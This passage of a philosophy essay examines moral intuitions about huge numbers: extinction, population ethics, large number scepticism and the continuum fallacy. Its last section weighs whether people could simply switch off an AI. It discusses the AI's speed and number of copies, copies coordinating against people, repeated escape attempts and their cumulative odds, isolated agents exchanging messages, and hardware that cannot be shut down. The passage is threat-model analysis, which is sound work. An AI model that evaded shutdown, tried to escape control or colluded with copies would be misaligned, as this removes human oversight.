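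Schubert and colleagues also think that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. They used the zebra and sterilisation scenarios to weaken that sympathy, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. But the zebra result is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. People may value a species for its own sake, without thinking about the lives of zebras not yet born. The higher share would then reflect concern for species and be little evidence of how people count future individuals.

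Some people may have considered the future and decided that those who never come to exist lose nothing. Participants in the preliminary study rated how far they agreed that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4, so the public seems divided or unsure about this claim. People who agreed more strongly were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

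In the groups that read the promise of a happy future, 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans still chose the first 80%. Some may have ignored the promise because they firmly believed that possible people lose nothing if they never exist, but the figures don't measure how many participants held that view. The text also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which someone with that view could still regret. And some of those who weren't persuaded may not have believed in a world without war, crime or sadness.

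The happy-future version changed several things at once, including the length of the future, its quality and the certainty of recovery. Schubert called it a very strong manipulation and wasn't sure that a milder one would persuade as many people. Its effect still suggests that expectations about the future matter. In the preliminary study, people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51, much stronger than the one for creating happy people). Schubert suspected that pessimism about the future was a key reason for the low figures, because participants in one early study expected it to be slightly worse than the present. But the average in the published study was slightly above "about as good as the present world", so most people may expect the future to be much like the present.

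The experiment can't show how strongly people respond to the number of future lives, because none of its versions varied that number. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of future generations in the reminder while keeping the quality of life the same. If a similar share of people found extinction uniquely bad whatever the number, they would be thinking about the future but not about its size.

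In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views about extinction may be relatively unstable. This weakens Example 2 as evidence. If someone would reverse their answer to the bare question after being reminded that survivors have descendants, we can infer little from their first answer about how much they value those descendants.

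It is less clear that the second answer is better. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether they resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view. But high scorers may differ from other people in many ways, and the study didn't make anyone reflect. A text that focused on the suffering of the dying might have moved people in the other direction. An audience member at Schubert's talk asked about such a version, and Schubert said the team hadn't considered it.

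### When value doesn't add up

Someone can think carefully about the size of the future and still accept Example 2 because they don't believe that a world's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it. Average utilitarians hold that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. If future people would live about as well as people do now, adding ten generations or ten million would leave the average about the same. An average utilitarian who gave little weight to the size of the future would therefore be applying their theory correctly.

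Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this defence may fail in practice. (An axiology is a theory of how good different outcomes are.) They prove that if enough individuals exist regardless of what we choose, average utilitarians will make nearly the same judgements as people who add up welfare. This background population might include past humans, wild animals and beings on distant planets.

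Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion more people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising welfare gives an average of 2, while creating people gives an average just below 1.5. An average utilitarian will therefore prefer to raise welfare, however many people we could create. Now suppose 10^15 animals with a welfare of 0 have also lived. Raising the people's welfare to 2 gives an average of about 0.00002 across the whole world, while creating the trillion people gives about 0.0015. The second average is 75 times as high, so the average utilitarian now prefers to create them.

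The general result comes from a short formula. If a group of n individuals with average welfare w joins a background of B individuals with average welfare c, the average changes by

n(w − c) / (n + B)

When B is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(w − c). Each individual contributes the amount by which their welfare exceeds c, so a million times as many people contribute a million times as much. Philosophers call the theory that uses this sum critical-level utilitarianism, because adding a person improves the world only if their welfare is above a certain level, which here is set by the background population.

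In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) work out what this could mean for extinction. They assume ten billion people now and 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2, and compare saving that future with raising the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5. For an average utilitarian, saving the future is worth only about twice as much if there is no background population, about 4,000 times as much if there are 10^13 background individuals at a welfare of 0, and about 40 million times as much if there are 10^20. The last figure is within about 0.1% of the critical-level utilitarian figure.

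The figure of 10^13 is a cautious estimate for past mammals. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any given time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. They count each year of a mammal's life as a year of a mouse's life. They then weight a human year about 2,875 times as heavily as a mouse year, because humans have about that many times more neurons in the cortex. The total is about 2.3 × 10^13 human lives of a hundred years. To reach 10^20, they imagine a thousand alien civilisations, each as large as the human future.

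An average utilitarian could reply that we should count only the people our choices can affect. Dinosaurs and distant aliens seem irrelevant to whether we should prevent extinction, and it would be strange to change our priorities after learning that more mice had lived than we thought. Tarsney and Thomas answer that we usually have reason to do something because it makes the world better, and that it is hard to see why improving only the part we can affect should matter if the world as a whole gets worse.

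They also show that the restriction can put people with identical values in conflict. Suppose that Anna and Ben both want to maximise the average welfare of everyone who lives from the time of their choice onwards. Anna chooses first, between creating a person with welfare 0 who will die before Ben chooses and a person with welfare −1 who will live during Ben's time. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person and create the one at 6, which gives Anna an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will create three people at 5 to raise the average, and Anna's average will be 3.5. So she has a reason to create the person at −1, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to that outcome.

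However, average utilitarians who do count the whole world also have a problem. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that the inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy want us to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. Average utilitarians on Earth would then have to change their priorities, although nobody on Earth was any better or worse off.

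A large background population doesn't guarantee that extinction is bad, either. If that population lived better than future humans would, adding those humans would lower the average, so by this theory their absence would be an improvement. If the background is mostly wild animals with short lives, its average welfare is probably close to zero, and most good human lives would raise it. If it is mostly alien civilisations, nobody knows its average welfare.

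The convergence extends to some theories that penalise inequality, but not all of them favour large numbers of good lives. One ranks individuals from worst off to best off and reduces the weight given to their welfare by a fixed proportion at each rank. Under this theory, adding excellent lives can make the world worse merely because enough slightly better lives already exist, which Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy to us".

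Their 2020 calculations concern how bad an extinction would be, not the value of slightly reducing its probability, which also depends on how someone who rejects adding should treat risk. The paper also leaves for later work the theories on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. One defense of Example 2, that people who never exist lose nothing, relies on a theory of that kind, so the number of mice that have ever lived gives someone who holds it no reason to change their mind.

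## Extending moral judgements from small numbers to very large ones

Theories on which welfare doesn't simply add up owe much of their appeal to one imaginary comparison. If welfare does add up, then enough lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent lives, or any larger number of excellent lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most philosophers find it impossible to believe. If their intuition is reliable, it is evidence that the value of a world isn't the sum of the welfare in it, and someone who accepts Example 2 can use that to explain why billions of future lives might add so little value.

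Large number scepticism is the view that moral intuitions about very large numbers deserve little or no trust, because nobody can grasp such numbers. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, sets out the sceptics' argument before criticising it:

1. Nobody can imagine very large numbers in the way these comparisons require.
2. An intuition about such a comparison is reliable only if the person can imagine the numbers in it.
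3. So nobody has reliable intuitions about such comparisons.

Sceptics still accept some claims about large numbers. We can know that seven billion mild pains are worse than 100,000 equally mild ones without picturing seven billion of anything, because we can apply the principle that more pain is worse. That principle isn't enough to judge the Repugnant Conclusion, where the larger population also has worse lives. Judging it requires weighing the quality of the lives against their number, and sceptics think our imagination fails at this.

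### Why sceptics distrust the intuition

In *Weighing lives*, Broome (2004) compares moral judgement to bridge building. The first builders could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of handling wood. When engineers began to span wide rivers with steel and concrete, they could no longer trust their eyes and had to calculate. A suspension bridge's cables, for example, look much too thin to hold it up. Broome argues that moral intuitions come from "our homely interactions with the few people we have to deal with", so judgements about very large numbers have to rely on theory instead.

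Broome adds that moralists depend on theory even more than engineers do, because a falling bridge exposes a bad calculation and nothing similar exposes a bad moral theory. As he says, this is a reason for care, but it also weakens the comparison. Engineers can trust their calculations over their eyes partly because their bridges stay up, and no moral theory about tens of billions of people has such a record. Theories that give the same answers in familiar cases can also give different answers in enormous ones. Adding up welfare and averaging it produce the same ranking whenever the number of people is fixed, as it is in most everyday decisions, but they give different answers about the Repugnant Conclusion.

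Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and tries to explain why it seems false. Huemer compares World A, which has a million people at a welfare level of 100, with World Z, which has 100 million people at a level of 3. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. World Z has three times as much total welfare, but most people intuitively favour World A.

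Huemer suspects that people compare worlds by imagining living in each and asking which they would prefer. That method ignores how many others get to live, so it can't settle whether the number matters. He also argues, following Broome, that all large numbers feel much alike. Most people would be hardly more excited by the promise of a billion years of some pleasure than by the promise of a million.

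People also underestimate what small quantities amount to when repeated. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. In one experiment, people were more willing to wear seat belts when told the lifetime risk of injury rather than the risk per trip. Huemer thinks the same mistake leads people to deny that any number of slightly good lives could be worth a million wonderful ones.

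The last distortion on his list is in how people imagine the lives themselves. They have trouble telling a life at a level of 2 from one at −1, and someone who pictures a lifetime of uniform mild pleasure may imagine being bored by it, which makes the life seem worse than intended.

Two of these distortions, the preference for living in World A and the difficulty of judging modest lives, would arise even if World Z were small, so they aren't evidence for large number scepticism in particular. The comparison with folded paper also weakens the intuition less than it seems to. Anyone can calculate how thick the paper would be, but the question in dispute is whether slightly good lives add up in the same way. Huemer has to show that they do before he can call the intuition a mistake about repeated quantities.

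He has a separate argument that World Z is better than World A, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a large number. World A has one million people at a welfare level of 100. In World A+, those people are at 101, and there are 99 million more whose lives are slightly good, at a level of 1. World A+ seems better than World A, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. World Z has the same 100 million people as World A+, but all at level 3, so it has more total welfare and no inequality. If World Z is better than World A+, and World A+ is better than World A, then World Z is better than World A.

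Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can accept both steps, since the original million gain from the first, and the second raises total welfare among people who exist either way. But compared directly with World A, World Z is, on their view, worse for the original million and better for nobody. Their rankings are then circular, which Huemer regards as a serious drawback. Those who are more certain that World Z is worse than World A than they are of his principles can still reject one of the principles. They would then be relying on the intuition that sceptics tell them to distrust, so the question is again whether that distrust is justified.

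### Pummer's argument from smaller cases

Pummer accepts that people cannot imagine very large numbers. He asks what they would think if they could, and tries to work out the answer from numbers they can imagine. His example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with minute-long, mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. Many people believe that no number of these pains would be worse than the torture.

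A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so someone who can imagine mild hangnail pains going on for a year can, in a sense, imagine 525,000 of them. Someone who imagines 16 people who each have such a year has imagined 16 years' worth. Pummer therefore asks whether the torture is worse than 4 years of hangnail pains, and then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years. (In the original comparison each person has only one pain. He thinks that spreading the pains out makes them no worse, so the judgement should be at least as firm there.)

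He then considers the possibility that people would judge some number of hangnail pains worse than the torture if they could imagine it. If so, they should become less confident that the torture was worse as the series climbed towards that number. But many people are just as confident at 128 years as at 8. He concludes that there is probably no such number, and that people would still think the torture was worse if they could imagine any number of hangnail pains. He argues that people have a reason to believe something now if they have good grounds to think it would seem true to them under better conditions.

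Some sceptics may answer that their confidence does fall a little. Pummer suggests they may be noticing that the hangnail pains get worse in total, which is true but doesn't show that the total ever becomes worse than the torture. He doubts that imagining a larger crowd makes anyone less sure that preventing the torture and murder of a child is better than giving each person in the crowd one lick of a lollipop. His conclusion applies only to people whose confidence holds steady, and he doesn't say how strong their reason is compared with the arguments on the other side.

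He also considers a series that seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. It might seem that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 seem worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three, and so on. If confidence in these judgements stayed steady as the series continued, about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years' worth, would seem worse than two years of torture.

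Pummer replies that many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes, hours or days, and doubt that any number of hangnail pains would be worse. At this rate, an hour of torture corresponds to 36 million hangnail pains, or about 68 years' worth, which is well within the range of his series. The sceptic therefore can't say that people lose confidence merely because the numbers have become unimaginable.

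### Does steady confidence show anything?

Pummer's series covers only a 32-fold range, from 4 to 128 years of hangnail pains. Suppose someone believes that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than a second of torture, however long the torture lasts. To them, 4 years of hangnail pains are about 1/300,000 as bad as the two years of torture, and 128 years are about 1/9,400 as bad. They would be practically certain at both ends of the series that the torture was worse, so their confidence would hardly change, even though they think that 1.2 million years of hangnail pains would be worse than the torture.

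Pummer mentions that football fans may have a decent grasp of the size of a stadium crowd. If 60,000 people each suffered for a year, the series would get a twentieth of the way to 1.2 million years, which is a much better test. But he also says it might take billions or trillions of years of such suffering to outweigh the torture, in which case even a full stadium would be far too few people.

Scope insensitivity creates another problem, because it would keep confidence constant whatever the truth was. If a person's sense of how bad the hangnail pains are had an elasticity of 0.02, as in the mall survey of birds, a 32-fold increase in the number of pains would make them seem only about 7% worse. With an elasticity of 0.25, they would seem 2.4 times as bad. Steady confidence would then reflect the person's weak response to number, so we could not infer from it what someone who responded properly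 would think.

Pummer has a good reply to this. People who think that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than a second of torture presumably don't think the same of ten, so the number of pains changed their verdict. If the number stops making a difference when the pains are compared with two years of torture, general insensitivity to number seems a poor explanation. Pummer can add that the sceptic's original complaint was about numbers too large to imagine. Someone who also distrusts judgements about 128 years of hangnail pains has a much wider complaint, and must give up many judgements that sceptics normally accept.

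The reply works against complete insensitivity, but weak sensitivity could still explain the pattern. Suppose that torture seems worse in proportion to how long it lasts, while the hangnail pains have an elasticity of 0.25. A minute of torture would seem 60 times as bad as a second, so matching it would take 60⁴, or about 13 million, times as many hangnail pains, roughly 250,000 years' worth. Someone with these feelings would find a number of hangnail pains that outweighed a second of torture but fail to find one that outweighed a minute, and might conclude that no such number exists.

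Huemer explains intuitions about pleasure in a similar way. Some philosophers think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but a single second of ecstasy seems less good than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He thinks the difference disappears because the period of mild pleasure needed to outweigh one second of ecstasy is short enough to imagine. Pummer could say that fifty years of ecstasy differ in kind from a second, but he would then need to explain why making an experience longer means that no number of milder ones can outweigh it.

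### Comparing unlike harms

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) argues that the sceptics' case is unconvincing. He responds to Broome and Huemer, and to Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton, who rely more on experiments. In his view, none of four kinds of evidence should persuade anyone to become a sceptic: weak responses to size in surveys of what people would pay, declining sensitivity to additional deaths, the limits of the basic number systems in the mind and brain, and the stronger emotional pull of single victims.

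Some of the survey evidence supports his conclusion. Many people did better when they could see two numbers at once, and rewording war deaths as deaths per day made the response almost proportional. These results suggest that people can judge large numbers sensibly when they are presented in a suitable format. The limits of the mind's number systems may matter less than sceptics suppose, since people use written numbers and arithmetic to reason about quantities they can't picture. Sceptics can reply that an arithmetical result still has to affect a person's moral judgement, and that the surveys show it often has little effect.

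In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding (2022) raises a different difficulty for sceptics. It concerns value lexicality, the view that no amount of one bad thing, such as mild discomfort, can be worse than a single instance of another, such as extreme suffering. Vinding points out that donation studies compare different amounts of the same harm. Plausibly, 200,000 dying birds deserve more help than 2,000, so people who offer the same for both are probably making a mistake. But the studies don't compare torture with mild discomfort, and no similar principle shows that someone who refuses to trade them is wrong.

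Vinding illustrates this with ugly art. A person might think that ugly art is bad in itself, but that no amount of it is as bad as extreme suffering. It would be odd to explain this view by saying that they had failed to appreciate how many ugly paintings there could be. They think the two evils differ in kind, and he says a person can think the same about discomfort and agony.

He grants that a weak response to number might also affect comparisons between unlike harms. But he argues that there is also a bias in the other direction, since people who feel fine can't imagine how bad extreme suffering is. Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture, called it "a pain without points of reference". If people underestimate both the number of hangnail pains and the intensity of the torture, the biases alone don't show which way to correct the judgement. This is a good answer to sceptics who think that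 with better imagination we would judge the hangnail pains worse, but a weaker defence of the intuition's reliability, because it adds a second reason to think the intuition is inaccurate.

Vinding also distinguishes imaginary cases from real ones. In real life, nobody can be sure that a person who seems mildly uncomfortable isn't in agony. If one in a million such people were in agony, a billion of them would include about a thousand who were. Someone who accepts value lexicality should therefore care about numbers in practice. Some people may hesitate over the imaginary case because they can't set such doubts aside.

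### Whether philosophers judge strange cases better

Philosophers have more practice than other people at judging cases that could never happen. Kauppinen defends their use of such cases in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, though his examples involve a few deaths rather than billions. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path.

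Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases changed philosophers' answers. When Switch came first, 54% rated turning the trolley and pushing the man as equally bad, compared with 73% when Footbridge came first. In a later study where philosophers were told to reflect carefully, the figures were about 23% and 39%. The order doesn't affect which act is worse, so these results are evidence that the philosophers' judgements are unreliable.

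Kauppinen thinks the experiments removed the practices that make philosophers good at judging cases. Philosophers normally use a case to test a particular theory, and compare it with other cases that differ in one respect. They give less weight to intuitions that feel weak, check their intuitions against general principles, and publish them for colleagues to criticise. If one philosopher condemns turning the trolley only because they had just considered Footbridge, others who met the cases in a different order are likely to object.

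Criticism can remove errors that differ from one philosopher to another, but it is less likely to remove an error that everyone shares. Broome claims that even the best philosophers can't grasp tens of billions of people. If he is right, agreement among colleagues would show only that they have the same limitation. Kauppinen admits that philosophical debate is also risky because the people who best understand what a case is meant to test may already be committed to one answer.

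Kauppinen also describes a runaway trolley case with six options, each leading to different deaths. Most people can't compare all six at once, and he says the only remedy is for philosophers not to form an intuition about the case. He works out his own answer from principles he has tested on simpler pairs. A large number sceptic recommends the same procedure for the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts Kauppinen's defence but rejects this recommendation would have to show that ten billion lives are easier to judge than six options.

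### Chains of small steps

Some philosophers try to reach the Repugnant Conclusion through a series of small changes instead of relying on intuitions about enormous populations. Parfit offered an argument of this kind in 2016. It seems plausible that, for any population with good lives, a much larger population with slightly less good lives would be better. The argument starts with many excellent lives and moves to a larger population with slightly worse ones, then repeats this step until the lives are barely worth living. If each population is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

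Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, shows that this doesn't follow. Even if welfare falls at every step, it may never reach the level of a life barely worth living. Take the series

50 + 50/2^k

where k is the number of steps. Welfare starts at 100 and falls to 75, 62.5 and 56.25. Each drop is half the size of the one before, so the series continues for ever without reaching 50, let alone 1. Broome calls the assumption that a falling series must eventually reach any lower level the continuum fallacy. He finds it in Larry Temkin's argument about a series of pains that runs from torture down to a hangnail, where Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve had pointed it out in 2003.

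Broome uses a diagram and no scale of value, but a simple rule shows how every step can be an improvement. Let the value of a population be

V = w × n/(n + 30)

where w is the welfare of each person and n is the number of people in billions. More people make a population with good lives better, and higher welfare always makes it better. Now double the population at each step while welfare follows the series above.

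| Step | People (billions) | Welfare of each | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 75 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.5 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 80 | 56.25 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 50.05 | 49.9 |

The value keeps rising towards 50, so Parfit's plausible premise holds at every step. But a population at a welfare level of 1 has a value below 1 however many people it contains, so it can never be better than the original ten billion, whose value is 25. Someone who uses this rule can accept Parfit's premise and reject the Repugnant Conclusion without contradiction.

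The argument becomes valid if we add the stronger premise that some finite list of populations leads from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, with each population better than the one before. Broome calls this Sequential Substitution. It can seem just as plausible as Parfit's premise, since 99 drops of one point each would take people from 100 to 1, and surely enough additional people could make up for a single point.

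Under the rule above, a population at a welfare level of 26 would have to exceed 750 billion to be better than the original ten billion. At 25.1 it would have to exceed 7.5 trillion, and at 25.01, 75 trillion. At 25, no number would be enough. The population needed grows without limit as welfare approaches 25, so a series of improvements can't cross that level, even though there is no sudden jump in value there.

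Broome thinks people find the stronger premise attractive because they confuse it with Parfit's weaker one. Parfit's premise is that for every population there is some drop in welfare that additional people could outweigh, though the size of the drop can vary between populations. The stronger premise is that additional people could outweigh a drop of the same fixed size for every population. Broome compares this with an arrow in flight. Until it hits the target, the arrow always has some distance left to cover, but there is no fixed distance that it always has left. He argues that people can't reliably tell such similar claims apart by intuition.

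He also points out that Sequential Substitution is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion. If each population in a list is better than the one before, then the last is better than the first. Conversely, anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion has such a list with only two members. Even the weaker premise lacks general support, because many people think that adding someone to the population is neither good nor bad. Economists who assess road safety, for example, count the lives saved but not the children the survivors later have.

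This shows that people can reject the stronger premise, but not that they should. Someone may understand the difference and still find it incredible that a vast population at a level of 26 could be better than the original ten billion while no population at 25 could. That reaction, however, is also an intuition about enormous numbers. On the view Broome defended in 2004, neither this person nor someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion incredible should expect intuition to settle the dispute.

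Parfit had looked for a different solution, and thought that "better than" must be imprecise. Others have followed him, and Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes a version in which some of the steps are only 99% determinately true, so a long chain of them might not establish its conclusion. Broome answers that imprecision is unnecessary, and the rule above supports him, since it gives every population an exact value. If welfare came in tiny indivisible units, a series in which it kept falling would have to reach the bottom, and Parfit's argument would be valid. But Broome says its plausible premise could then fail at populations far larger than any that could exist.

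The rule has a drawback that shows up in Huemer's argument. If we make his worlds ten thousand times larger, so that World A has ten billion people, and apply the rule to average welfare where people are unequal, World A has a value of 25. World A+, with an average welfare of 2, has a value of about 1.9, even though everyone from World A is better off there and all the new people have good lives. Huemer's argument has only two steps, so the continuum fallacy doesn't affect it. Anyone who wants to avoid his conclusion has to give up a principle, as users of this rule do.

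### Extending Example 2 to a long future

Someone who holds the view in Example 2 could try Pummer's method. They would ask whether losing most people now alive would be only somewhat worse if the next generation were lost too. They would then ask the same about the next 2 generations, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. If they remained equally confident throughout, they might infer that they would give the same answer for any number of generations.

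That inference is weak. At 8 billion people each, the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate would make up 1.25 million generations, about 39,000 times the 32 at the end of the series. Suppose a person thinks that losing a future generation is 1% as bad as losing most people now alive. Losing 32 generations would then add 32% to the badness, which they could fairly call somewhat worse. Losing 1.25 million would add 12,500 times the badness of losing most people now alive. Their judgement of "somewhat worse" was correct by their own standard for every number they considered, but it would be badly wrong for 1.25 million generations.

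Vinding's point about unlike harms helps only if losing future generations differs in kind from losing people now alive. People who think it does, because those who never exist lose nothing, can already defend Example 2 without the series.

Their opponents can make the opposite mistake. The judgement that each additional generation lost would make extinction worse doesn't imply that losing a long future would be many times worse than losing most people now alive. If losing the next generation were half as bad as losing most people now alive, and losing each later generation were half as bad as losing the one before, then losing any number of future generations as well would make the outcome less than twice as bad. Example 2 is therefore consistent with caring about every generation.

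To show that the stakes are astronomical, opponents need to claim that each generation adds at least some fixed amount to them. Even if that amount were only a thousandth of the badness of losing most people now alive, 1.25 million generations would add 1,250 times the badness of that loss. This claim plays the same role in the argument as the fixed drop in Sequential Substitution, so people should not accept it merely because they agree that every generation matters.

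People can examine Example 2 without imagining a million generations, by asking whether the fortieth generation matters less than the fourth if its members live equally well. Under the halving rule, the eleventh generation counts about a thousandth as much as the first. A slower decline would delay the problem, but the weight of distant generations would still have to approach zero for the total to stay finite. Someone who compares one generation with another and finds no reason for such a decline has grounds to reject Example 2.

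## Judging agents that are faster, more numerous and more capable than people

Comparing single generations made Example 2 easier to judge. Example 1 can be broken down too, into five quantities that it leaves unstated: how fast the AI thinks, how many copies of it are running, how well they work together, how long they keep trying and how skilled they are. Anyone who pictures the AI as a clever person at a keyboard has already assumed a human value for all five.

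### Speed

An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets 50 weeks of thought, almost a year, in a single week. If it never rests, that week contains 8,400 working hours, which would take a person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year more than four years. People who picture the AI on a human scale miss this, because they imagine both sides thinking at the same pace, so that the AI has no more time to respond to a shutdown than the engineers have to plan it.

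| Time on the clock | At 10 times human speed | At 50 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 3.3 days | 17 days | 33 days |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 50 weeks | 1.9 years |

The range in the table comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It describes a powerful AI that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This much larger ratio doesn't measure relative thinking speed, because a computer may need a huge number of switches to do the work of one neuron.

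AI systems can already produce work faster than people can follow it. In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port 535,496 lines of code to a different language or system in 11 days. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or one every 1.8 seconds around the clock. The number of agents may have contributed as much to this pace as the speed of each one, but nobody could have checked every line as it appeared.

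### Number of copies

Example 1 sets billions of people against what sounds like a single machine. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who has just finished training it has enough hardware for a great many copies. Karnofsky measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetical operations. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP a second:

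10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion.

Karnofsky adapted these figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. He assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate, and that training uses about ten times the computation the report's central estimate says would be available that year. Both choices increase the number of copies, although Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions would give a larger number at a later date. The number of copies comes from dividing one uncertain number by another, so a tenfold error in either changes it tenfold. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP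 a second, there would be only about 30 million copies.

The number of copies running at any moment also depends on how long training took. Hardware that trained the model in a year could run 300 million copies at once. Training it in three months would require hardware four times as powerful, which could run over a billion copies if it ran them as efficiently as it trained the model.

Amodei's newer estimate is that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, which he says matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. That is about a hundredth of Karnofsky's number, but Amodei's copies are faster. Three million of them at 100 times human speed would do 300 million years of thinking in a year, as much as Karnofsky's copies would do at human speed. At 10 times human speed, they would do 30 million years. A reader commenting on *The Adolescence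 of Technology* similarly suggests that if such AI arrives soon, there will be enough computing power for tens of millions of copies at best.

Adding more agents and making one agent faster can increase the total amount of work by the same amount, but they aren't interchangeable. A hundred people can search a hundred buildings in the time one person takes to search one, but they can't work through a long argument a hundred times as fast if each step depends on the one before.

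The numbers in use today are much smaller. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its internal platform, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, though already more than one person could supervise individually. Hardware limits how many agents can run. *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* points out that anyone can copy software freely, but every additional chip costs money. Karnofsky expects the first copies to earn money to rent more hardware, and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have. A defender of Example 1 could reply that counting chips and controlling who gets them is much easier than tracking software.

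The count of billions of people on the human side also needs adjusting, because very few of them could find the right data centre and fewer still could cut its power.

### Coordination

Copies of one AI model begin with the same abilities and inclinations, so intuitions about large groups of people may not apply to them. Millions of people would struggle to keep a plot secret because some would object and others would talk, but millions of copies might not. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a world in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their smartest one to three AIs. He thought this would amount to "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

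Identical copies could still come into conflict, since each would read different documents and receive different instructions. They would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the others. If a test exposed one copy's bad intentions, people would have reason to suspect all of them.

Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs worked together against people, and leaves why they would do so to other essays. He says little about how they would do it, beyond that they could email each other. Communication is the easy part of coordination. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages. But AIs that can communicate may still not share a goal.

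This matters for the hope that AIs owned by rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks these checks could work against a single rogue system, but not if the AIs sided with each other. The claim in Example 1 that "we" could switch the AI off assumes that people would coordinate. A company that stopped using AI would lose business to competitors that carried on, and a government might fear losing ground to its rivals.

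### Persistence and skill

A human opponent gets tired, loses interest and eventually dies. *The Problem* compares a capable AI with Stockfish, a chess program that keeps working towards a win whatever its opponent does, although it has no human desire to win. An AI that pursued a goal in this way could keep looking for ways around its restrictions as long as it was running.

Small chances build up over many attempts. If each attempt to escape control had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is

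1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

In practice, defenders would learn from the attempts they caught, and an AI caught on its first attempt might not get another. The calculation is most worrying when failed attempts go unnoticed.

A reader who studies the inner workings of AI models argued for Example 1 in a comment on *The Problem*. The reader wrote that shutting down a language model is "super easy" because people usually run an agent inside a sealed software container and can press an "interrupt" button at any time. That is a good description of a program whose only copy sits in a known container, but Karnofsky thinks a fairly small amount of property safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AIs.

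MIRI's essay argues that AI could become much more capable than the best people, whom the human-scale picture of skill puts close to the top of the scale. It notes that the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could become, while engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It adds that within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing one to the strongest.

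The essay also claims that computers generally overtake people very soon after they can do a task at all. One commenter objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, and another, who defended the essay's main point, agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The objection matters for Example 1 because if AIs stay near human level for several years before they become vastly better, people can use the weaker ones to study and guard the stronger ones. The first commenter estimated that three years of this would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely.

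Skill may not lie on a single scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, so a silly mistake doesn't prove that an AI is weak in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that it is strong at anything else. Judging Example 1 requires measuring how good the AI is at the tasks that decide the contest, such as breaking into computers or deceiving its operators.

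### How people picture superhuman minds

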